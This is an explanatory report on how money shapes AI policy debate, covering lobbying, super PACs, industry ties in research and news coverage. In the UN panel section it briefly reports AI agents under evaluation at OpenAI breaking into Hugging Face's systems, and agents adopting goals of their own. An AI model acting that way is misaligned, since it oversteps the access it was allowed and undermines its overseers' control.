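In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow, although Young's worked mainly on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology since 2019, and $15.5 million to RAND in the spring of 2023.

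The article also reported that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, that an Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on the company's board, and that Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, had married Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would promote licensing rules that only the largest companies could meet.

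Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophes. It also said rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings, and Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks.

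Horizon's claim can be compared with an August 2022 page about the fellowship, where Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said there that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. This suggests that the funder hoped to attract people who shared its interests, a mild form of selection, but it doesn't show that anyone turned away applicants who disagreed.

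In April 2023, the month of a $5.5 million grant to RAND for work on AI risk, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott sent a proposal for AI licensing to several people at another philanthropic network and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. The timing alone doesn't establish that the grant bought the proposal. Politico describes both Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who could spend the grants at his discretion, as prominent effective altruists, so they probably held these concerns before the money arrived. The grant may have helped RAND do more of this work, but showing that it changed anyone's mind would require evidence that someone there held a different view beforehand.

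Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing AI risk at $330 million by 2023. They date the programme from 2016, so the average is somewhat more than $40 million a year. The figure predates most of the growth in AI policy work since the release of ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants individually, so a current total depends on which ones count as work on AI risk, the same choice of definition as in the think-tank example. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's total is larger partly because it covers several donors.

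Recent critics often trace the money one step further, to Anthropic. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI. "Ally" is a less precise term than those used in tax returns. For example, because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, a critic could call a grant from his foundation either philanthropy or Anthropic-allied money. Readers can test such a claim by checking whether the company itself paid the group or a funder with a stake in the company did.

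### Lobbying by companies

Companies and trade groups, like foundations, have people in Washington. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying reports for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms. They found that 3,570 people had lobbied on these subjects at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

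Another count covers each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, since one lobbyist can work for several clients. There were 6,110 such pairs in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Companies and their trade associations were the clients in 82% of them. Clients in the other 18% included unions, universities and advocacy groups, among them any AI-safety organisations that lobby.

The search misses some lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a client might write "energy infrastructure" when it means data centres, and that companies also lobby energy regulators, which lobbying reports do not cover. But the count also includes people who do little work on AI, since someone who lobbied on twenty subjects and mentioned AI once counts as much as someone who lobbied only on AI.

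The numbers also don't separate lobbying for regulation from lobbying against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, although OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund rival political networks. Lobbying for Anthropic's draft bill would be counted only as another mention of AI. A full count for 2026 won't be possible until late January 2027, after the fourth-quarter reports are due.

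*Generative Influence*, published by Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, concludes that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation". A rise in the number of lobbyists cannot show this, because companies hire more of them when new laws seem likely, and the threat of regulation may therefore have caused much of the lobbying. Congress also had other reasons to stall, including disagreement over whether federal rules should override state laws.

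### Who pays for the campaigns

Almost all of the $75.1 million raised by Leading the Future's lead committee came from four people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles the network's election filings, shows that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The lead committee sends money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republican ones.

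The filings show a common source that viewers could not guess from the advertisements. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes a Think Big advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The rival Public First network also tailored its message about Donald Trump to the voters it addressed. None of the advertisements Koltai highlights mentioned AI.

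Public First has a similar structure, except that a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, is at the top. It had given its three super PACs a total of $24.3 million by early November 2026, according to Koltai's figures. The super PACs also have some donors of their own, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million that the network is free to use in campaigns (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

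Anthropic's own $40 million, by contrast, cannot be used to influence elections. When Anthropic gave the first $20 million in February 2026, Bloomberg described it as a pledge to candidates who favour AI safety, and other outlets made the same assumption. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the restriction in April, after a reporter asked whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

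The restriction rules out a direct payment for election advertising, but the gift could still make more election spending possible. Money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns and raise the legal limit on the group's political spending. If politics must stay below half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending, a group that spends $40 million on education could spend almost $40 million on politics. Neither effect shows that Anthropic intended to increase election spending, and the size of both depends on how much the group would have spent on education without the gift.

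### Complaints about secrecy

Critics accuse the two networks of hiding different things. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter campaign-finance rules, complained to the Federal Election Commission about Think Big and American Mission. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) says that each super PAC sent virtually all of its money to a single shell company. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the two shell companies share a registration date and give mail centres as their addresses. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they follow the law.

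Public First has been criticized for not disclosing its donors. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. None of it could be Anthropic's restricted money, so other people had paid for the election spending without having to identify themselves. The article describes the secrecy as odd for a group that demands transparency from AI companies, but does not allege that it broke the law. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 openly, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

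Leading the Future is more open about its election donors, but its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, paid for the influencer scripts. Transformer also notes that the AI company Perplexity, a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI. Hidden donors are the bigger problem for studying who funds the debate. A study of messages loses more when suppliers are hidden, because the names of advertising firms and pollsters can show what a campaign bought.

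### AI-safety money and the staff revolt

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI-safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates during the election cycle. The figure comes from an analysis shared with Axios, and the article does not say who did the analysis. The figure includes the Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that is backed by technology workers and had raised $11.7 million, as well as gifts from individual AI researchers.

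One of those researchers works at OpenAI, whose president, Brockman, is among the main funders of the other side. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, used the employers named in donation records to show a wider split between OpenAI's staff and Brockman. He later withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of an employee revolt. An employer's name in an election filing is therefore weak evidence of what the employer wants. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.15 million under Anthropic's name, but Amodei and five other employees gave the money as individuals.

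### Why published totals disagree

Estimates of Leading the Future's income differ by tens of millions of dollars. NOTUS reported that the group's filing for 2025 showed $50.3 million, but CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) gives the group's own figure of $125 million for the same period. In April 2026 the network announced it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* found $75.5 million in the lead committee's filings up to the end of March, and Citation Needed later counted $80.8 million for the whole network. Koltai attributes the $125 million to election filings, but the filings add up to far less.

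An announced total can include pledges, or gifts to a nonprofit arm that never appear in election filings. If Leading the Future counted Brockman's second $25 million, its total included money that never arrived. The same caution applies to Public First Action, which said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Outsiders can check even less of that total than of Leading the Future's.

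Transfers within a network can make its spending look larger than it is. By early November, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, of which $40 million went to Think Big and American Mission, two other super PACs in its network. Citation Needed later put the whole network's spending on candidates at $37.6 million. Adding the $52 million and the $37.6 million, for a total of almost $90 million, would count most of the transferred money twice, once when Leading the Future sent it and again when the other super PACs spent it.

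Spending totals also depend on the date of the count. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put the network's spending as of mid-October at $28.4 million, over $9 million less than the later count. The $48 million that Curi reported covers many groups and individual donors, while the $28.4 million covers a single network, so comparing the two doesn't show that the safety side had spent far more.

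The broadest totals combine money from opposing sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups to elect candidates who favour their policies. It names both Anthropic and the funders of Leading the Future, although Anthropic's restricted gifts could not be used to elect anyone. The total is a fair measure of how much AI wealth has entered politics, but readers can infer little from it about the strength of the campaign against regulation.

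### From a payment to a position

Tracing can establish that a tie exists, how large it is and whether someone has hidden part of it, but not that the recipient changed position, because payment records do not include the recipient's earlier views. These records can even be a poor guide to what the donor wants. Hashim and Irwin point out that Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The network also endorsed New York's main AI safety law, the RAISE Act, after the governor had weakened it, yet spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had pushed for a stronger version.

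Money might also influence politicians without anyone spending it on their races. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who gives to candidates open to taking AI risk seriously, told Curi he worried that politicians "feel like they can't say anything" when a wealthy group might attack them. Transformer argues that Public First Action benefited in a similar way from the mistaken belief that Anthropic's millions would pay for election advertisements. If a candidate stays quiet for fear of an attack that never comes, no filing will record a payment. Researchers could look for this effect with a difference-in-differences comparison, checking whether, after the super PACs announced their funds, candidates who faced a serious threat of spending changed what they said about AI more than candidates in safe seats did.

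## Industry ties and disclosure in published research

Payment records show who gave money but rarely what the recipient concluded. A published paper states its conclusions and is often supposed to name its funders, so researchers can look for a funding effect by sorting papers by funder and comparing their conclusions.

### Reviews of passive smoking

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California examined review articles on passive smoking. Doctors and policymakers often rely on review articles, which summarize earlier research, but the published reviews reached different conclusions about whether passive smoking was harmful.

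Barnes and Bero searched two medical databases and a collection of conference proceedings, and found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who wrote it or what the study was testing. The assessors and one of the study's authors also classified each review's conclusion as "harmful" or "not harmful". Barnes and Bero counted a review's author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew that the author had taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. The reviews were little help in identifying these ties, since three quarters did not disclose their funding, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998).

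| Authors of the review | "Not harmful" | "Harmful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| No known affiliation | 10 | 65 | 75 |

Of the reviews by affiliated authors, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. The first group was therefore about seven times as likely to reach this conclusion. Studies of this kind usually report an odds ratio instead. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 among affiliated authors and 10 to 65 among the rest, so the odds ratio is

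(29 / 2) / (10 / 65) ≈ 94.

Barnes and Bero then used logistic regression to estimate the association with industry affiliation while holding constant the quality of the review, whether it was peer reviewed, which diseases it covered and when it appeared. The odds ratio barely changed, at 88. BMJ reported this as "88 times more likely", a common mistake that confuses odds with probability and makes a sevenfold difference sound more than ten times as large.

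The estimate is also imprecise. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* gives a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477. The interval is wide because only two affiliated reviews found harm. If two more had found harm, the simple odds ratio would have fallen from 94 to 44. Even an odds ratio of 16 would be a very strong association, though. The interval for quality ran from less than 0.1 to 67.5, so the study could not rule out that quality mattered too.

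Bero concludes that industry sponsorship "appears to influence the conclusions" of reviews, but the table is equally consistent with selection. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) describes a clearer sign of conversion, found in the tobacco archive. Philip Morris commissioned a review whose author first concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. After company executives commented, he changed this to say that its role was "less well established".

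Barnes and Bero's funders also had a stake. Bero acknowledges grants from the American Cancer Society and a University of California programme on tobacco-related disease. The blind scoring protected the quality ratings from any bias this caused. Later research has confirmed that passive smoking causes disease, and by that standard most of the affiliated reviews and ten of the others were wrong.

Researchers have also applied the design to a policy question, which is closer to much of the AI debate. The tobacco research centre at UCSF (2019) describes a study of 826 articles on tobacco harm reduction, the policy of moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products. Overall, 49% of the articles endorsed the policy, and industry support strongly predicted endorsement. Among the articles without obvious industry funding, 41% were in favour and 49% against. Including the funded articles therefore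 changed which side seemed to have more support. But the study relied on authors' own disclosures, so industry may have funded some of the other articles too.

### Hidden ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, measured how much disclosures of industry ties leave out. They collected 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for ties between the 1,210 authors and four companies that own social media platforms: Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They counted a tie if, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, an author had worked for one of the companies, received funding from it or collaborated with its employees.

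Readers could identify an industry tie in 20% of the articles. For 49% of the articles, the public records showed ties that the authors could have disclosed. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one such tie.

These figures do not mean that companies paid for half of the research, because the most common tie was a past collaboration, and one tied author was enough to count a paper with many authors. Only 21% of the authors had any tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

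Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the articles by shared references and found five clusters. Industry ties were unusually frequent in research on why people share misinformation, which often tested how individuals respond to false headlines. They were unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads on it. For mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis, the share of tied papers was about what one would expect by chance.

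A focus on users' choices suits companies that would prefer less attention to their products' design. Agenda-setting would produce this pattern, but the study could not show whether ties led researchers to change subject or companies chose researchers who already studied users. Access to data may also explain the pattern, since some experiments are hard to run without a platform's help. The study compared topics rather than findings, so it doesn't show that industry-tied papers on misinformation reached more favourable conclusions than independent papers on the same question.

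Papers with industry ties also received about twice as much attention as the others, counting academic citations, news coverage, social media posts and policy documents. If the ties caused the extra attention, that would be facilitation. But companies may prefer to work with researchers who are already prominent.

Some of the editors and reviewers who judged the papers also had industry ties. Of 80 academic editors, 34% had at least one tie, and none of the published articles disclosed an editor's ties. Reviewers are usually anonymous, but among the 82 whose names the journals published, 30% had ties recent enough to require disclosure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues applied that rate to the anonymous reviewers and estimated that about 80% of the articles had an industry tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This is a much looser measure than funding, and the named reviewers may not be typical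 of the anonymous ones.

Outsiders cannot easily recheck the results because the researchers withheld their data to avoid identifying individuals. They did disclose their own interests, including that two of them belong to a Microsoft-supported research centre and that Google and Meta paid for accommodation at conferences.

### How missing ties distort comparisons

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also used the editors to test their search, because many academics post CVs online that list grants never mentioned in a paper or a company announcement. Public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor (plausible range 5% to 25%).

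Such a search should find more than 14% of funded papers, because there are several chances to find a tie for each paper. If an author had funding in all five years of a disclosure period, and each year's funding had an independent 14% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one year's funding would be 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%. In practice the years are not independent, since a person who keeps one grant out of the public record probably keeps out others.

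Undetected ties make funded and independent research look more alike than they are, because some of the papers that a study counts as independent in fact had funding. Let *p* be the share of papers with funding and *d* the share of those that the search detects. If the detected papers are typical of all funded papers, then

observed difference = true difference × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* × *d*).

Suppose that 60% of funded papers and 30% of independent papers reach a conclusion the industry likes, a true difference of 30 percentage points.

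| Share of papers with funding | All ties detected | Half detected | 14% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 points | 22.5 points | 19 points |
| 70% | 30 points | 14 points | 10 points |

Low detection distorts comparisons most in fields where most papers are funded. If 70% of papers are funded and only 14% of those are detected, two thirds of the papers that appear independent are actually funded. Finding only a small difference between the two groups in such a field would be weak evidence that money had little effect. Similarly, Barnes and Bero may have underestimated the effect of funding in tobacco research if some of their 75 unaffiliated reviews had hidden industry support.

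The detected papers may also be unusual, which could bias the comparison in either direction. If the most scrupulous researchers disclose their funding and also resist pressure best, the comparison will understate the effect of funding. But if large grants are easier to find than small ones and influence people more, the comparison could overstate it.

Comparisons between kinds of funder can also be skewed, because philanthropic grants tend to leave more of a public record than company gifts do. If a search found 90% of philanthropic ties but 14% of company ties, it would count more than six philanthropic ties for every company tie, even if the true numbers were equal. The 14% comes from social media research and may not carry over to AI, but a study of AI would still need to estimate a detection rate for each kind of funder before comparing them.

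### Company ties in AI research

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made an early attempt to measure these ties in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compared large technology companies' influence on academia with that of the tobacco industry. They examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a large majority of these faculty had at some point worked for a large technology company or received money or awards from one.

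The finding predates ChatGPT and the recent growth of AI companies, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The phrase "at some point" also covers very different relationships, from an old award to a current salary. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether faculty members with ties reached different conclusions about the technology than those without. If nearly everyone in a field has a tie, few people remain for such a comparison.

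A larger study, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), covers language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Bosten and Kleinberg used a program to sort the affiliations printed on 58,687 papers into companies and non-profit institutions, and found that 28% of the papers had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022. Among publication venues, it was highest at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, at 35%, compared with 18% at workshops.

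Bosten and Kleinberg call each of these papers a conflict of interest, by which they mean that an author has an interest that could interfere with their judgement, whether or not it did. Their count measures employment rather than funding, so a professor with a large Google grant but only a university affiliation counts as purely academic. They point out that the association behind the field's main conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts, and they propose adding a simple statement to the submission form.

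Other studies examine how funding relates to the influence of research and to scientists' use of AI models. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers had more influence on later research and increasingly cited other industry-funded papers. This could mean that money is steering the field, or it could reflect companies' computing power, which lets them do research that others want to build on. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) found that funding sources explained only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of the variation in how scientists use AI models, less than the year or the scientific field did.

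Company support can also have benefits. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites evidence that academics with industry funding publish more and can pursue more novel questions. It also cites research that found conflicts of interest in peer review at a major conference on AI fairness and accountability. Both may be true, since a company can pay for good research and still have some say in which research gets done.

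The clearest disclosure dispute over AI policy concerns *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which argued that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of its seventeen authors had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the piece reflected their personal views, but it did not name the companies.

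The omission matters because regulation could affect these companies, and a legislator who saw their names might have read the article differently. Casper and colleagues describe calls for more evidence as a tactic that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay rules. However, they identified no such affiliation for the other twelve authors, who made the same argument. Casper and colleagues also take a side in this dispute, since they want governments to pass rules now that would produce more evidence about AI's risks. The affiliations justify examining the article's argument closely, but they are not evidence that any of the five would have written something different without them.

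### The AI Impacts survey

Critics of philanthropic funding raise a similar objection to the most widely quoted surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, has surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. In its 2022 survey, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 5%. When the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, the median was 10%. Campaigners turned the second figure into the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI.

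The claim about extinction rested on answers from about 160 researchers. AI Impacts had contacted more than 4,000, of whom roughly 740 responded, and only some of those saw the extinction question. Critics argued that people worried about AI were more likely to take part, and that AI Impacts had reason to ask about extinction because its funders and staff shared that worry.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers, and Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was again 5% on the general question. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts offered payment and revealed little about the content in its invitations, so that people's views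 on risk would be less likely to affect whether they took part. About 15% of those invited responded, so some bias could remain.

The larger sample addresses the complaint about sample size better than the complaint about funding. A survey can get honest answers from thousands of people and still reflect its designers' choice of questions. The 2023 results show how much wording can matter. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but when the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2116.

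Nothing in the public record shows that Open Philanthropy chose the questions or altered the results. Its grants seem to have made it possible to ask many researchers about extinction. That would be facilitation, and perhaps also agenda-setting if other funders would have paid for questions about discrimination or jobs instead. A team with no safety funding could test the funding's influence by putting the same questions to a new random sample and adding questions of its own. If the shared questions produced similar answers, the funding would be a poor explanation for them. Any differences between the answers to the new questions and the original ones would show how much the results depended on what each team chose to ask.

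### The UN panel on AI

In September 2026 a dispute about funding reached the United Nations. The General Assembly had created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI the year before. On 21 September the panel published a brief on the incident in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that stopping the incident does not guarantee that humans can reliably control AI agents, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

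Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which is different from conceding that they affected the brief.

At least one tie of this kind is public. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, is also co-president of LawZero, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. LawZero is a nonprofit that researches safer AI, and its first backers in 2025 included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, like Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

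It is hard to say which way such a tie would push the panel. An investor in Anthropic might welcome criticism of OpenAI but would have less reason to welcome the finding about training methods, which could also apply to Anthropic. A philanthropist who fears losing control of AI might want that finding publicized. The same donors can have both interests, so almost any conclusion would suit them in some way.

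Other members work for AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The day after the brief appeared, Barral and other panel members warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. She said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026).

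A critic could attribute Bengio's alarm to his donors and Barral's calm to her employer. Their earlier statements can test these explanations, but only imperfectly. Bengio began warning publicly about catastrophic risks in 2023, two years before LawZero existed, which suggests that its backers selected someone who already agreed with them. But Open Philanthropy had also given $2.4 million in 2017 to Mila, the research institute he founded, for work on the risks of advanced AI. A study that treated LawZero as his first connection to these funders would start measuring too late. For Barral, a study could compare her current statements with what she said about AI risk before she joined Google.

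Clearer rules would help readers judge both kinds of tie. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, notes that the panel's founding document set out no process for adopting rules of procedure, whereas the international panels on climate and biodiversity have rules on conflicts of interest. In July 2026, before the dispute, Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* pointed out that the panel named its donors but not how much they gave. It also asked how the panel discloses and manages its members' interests, and warned that governments, which appoint the members, could threaten the panel's independence too.

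### Why conclusions about AI risk are harder to test

Barnes and Bero sorted research on passive smoking by funder and compared its conclusions about harm. No published study appears to have done the same for AI risk. Existing AI studies count affiliations, citations or research practices. Because the data are partly public, someone could publish such a comparison at any time, but it would be much harder to interpret than the tobacco study.

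Many conclusions about AI risk are forecasts. Suppose one paper gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 2%. Nobody can check either figure now. Even if 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, that outcome will barely favour the second paper, because the first gave it a 90% chance and the second 98%, a ratio of only 1.09.

The other reason is that employment, belief and funding tend to go together. A researcher who fears a catastrophe may look for a job at a safety organisation, which then pays them to study catastrophes. Someone who thinks the fear is exaggerated may prefer to build products at a company. Suppose that 45 of 50 researchers at philanthropically funded safety groups were already worried before they joined, compared with 10 of 50 at companies. To separate the effect of the job from that of earlier belief, a study would have to compare people who started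 with the same view. But in this example only 5 unworried people joined the safety groups and only 10 worried people joined the companies, so the estimate would depend on very few people, just as Barnes and Bero's estimate depended on two reviews.

Following individuals over time would be more informative. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, and the same comparison would work for people who join a philanthropically funded group. Adding a comparison group of researchers who did not change jobs would make this a difference-in-differences study, though some researchers might have moved because their views had already changed.

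Researchers could also look for a funding effect on narrower claims. For example, a company and an outside laboratory could run the same safety test on the same model. Companies might regularly report fewer failures for their own models than outsiders find, and groups with safety funding might regularly report more than other outsiders do. Researchers could measure both differences against repeated tests under agreed conditions.

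## Content analysis of news coverage

Far more people follow the news than read research papers, so if money affects what the public believes about AI risk, it probably does so partly through news coverage. Researchers measure coverage with content analysis. They apply written rules that another team could follow, and count, for example, how many articles quote a company or mention extinction.

### From articles to counts

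Researchers first decide which articles their results should describe. For example, they might search ten newspapers for every article from one year that contains "artificial intelligence", then pick 500 at random. The search words can bias the result. A search for "AI safety" would return a larger share of warnings than a search for "AI", and sampling at random from those articles would not correct the bias.

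The next step is to write the codebook, a list of questions to answer about each article, with definitions and rules for doubtful cases. Some questions are about sources, such as whom the article quotes and who employs them. The codebook needs a rule for how to count a professor who also works for Google. Other questions are about framing, such as whether the article presents AI mainly as a danger or as a race with China. Framing questions need more judgement because one article can contain several frames.

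Two or more people then code the same articles separately so the team can check intercoder reliability. For example, two coders might each read the same 100 articles and record whether each one mentions existential risk.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Coder A: no | 3 | 90 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The coders agree on 94 articles, which sounds excellent. But each of them answers "no" 93% of the time, so they would usually agree even if they were guessing. The agreement expected by chance is

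(0.07 × 0.07) + (0.93 × 0.93) ≈ 0.87.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of reliability, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

(0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54.

That kappa is mediocre, since researchers often look for 0.8 or more. The table shows that at least one coder saw existential risk in ten articles, but both coders saw it in only four of them. Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare topics, and existential risk is fairly rare in the news. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that a codebook is fair, because two coders who share an assumption can agree perfectly.

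### Balance in climate reporting

Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004) is the best-known model for this kind of study. They searched four leading US newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for "global warming" from 1988 to 2002. Excluding opinion pieces and letters, they found 3,543 news articles and sampled roughly every sixth one in date order, for a total of 636.

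Boykoff and Boykoff analyzed 340 news articles that discussed whether humans were contributing to global warming. They found that 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of the warming. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human contribution. The rest split almost evenly between articles that emphasized doubts about the human contribution and articles that presented only the view that humans were contributing.

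Boykoff and Boykoff judged news coverage against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which expressed growing confidence that humans were warming the planet. Journalists usually regard equal attention as fair, but by this benchmark the balanced articles made a small group of sceptics look like half of a scientific dispute.

The two authors agreed 93% of the time in a pilot test, but they did not correct this figure for chance. If the same rate held for the question about human contribution, and both coders used the four categories in the published proportions, kappa would be about 0.88. They also coded how 367 articles treated action on warming, and 78% of those fell into one category. Under the same assumptions, 93% agreement on that question would give a kappa of only 0.81.

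Boykoff and Boykoff's study is weaker evidence about the effect of funding. In 1988 and 1989 most coverage emphasized the human contribution to global warming. Balanced accounts became the most common kind in 1990, as sceptics became more prominent and the issue more political. Boykoff and Boykoff explain the result mainly by journalists' habit of presenting both sides. They also describe a plan, leaked in 1998, in which oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups proposed spending $600,000 on media relations and judging their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. The plan is good evidence of what the group wanted, but this particular budget cannot have caused the shift in coverage, which had begun eight years earlier.

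Their coding of action also drew criticism. They treated immediate, mandatory measures as the scientific position and counted balanced coverage of other options as a departure from it. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that journalists gave false balance on the science but objects that the analysis mixes scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. This is a good objection because climate scientists can predict how a policy would affect temperatures, but choosing the policy also requires weighing costs.

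AI risk has no benchmark comparable to the IPCC reports, even on the factual question, because leading researchers disagree so widely about the danger. An article that gives equal space to a researcher who fears extinction and one who dismisses the fear may be describing the field accurately. A content analysis can therefore measure how outlets differ in covering extinction risk, but it cannot show which coverage is distorted.

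### Whom journalists quote

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied a third of the sources, nearly twice as many as academia and six times as many as government. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) adds that 12% of articles mentioned Elon Musk.

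The press release describes industry's one-third share as a share of articles, but the factsheet counted sources. The two shares can differ because one article can quote several people. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a later Reuters Institute factsheet, reports that academics made up about 17% of sources in the 2018 study, which fits the claim that industry had nearly twice as many.
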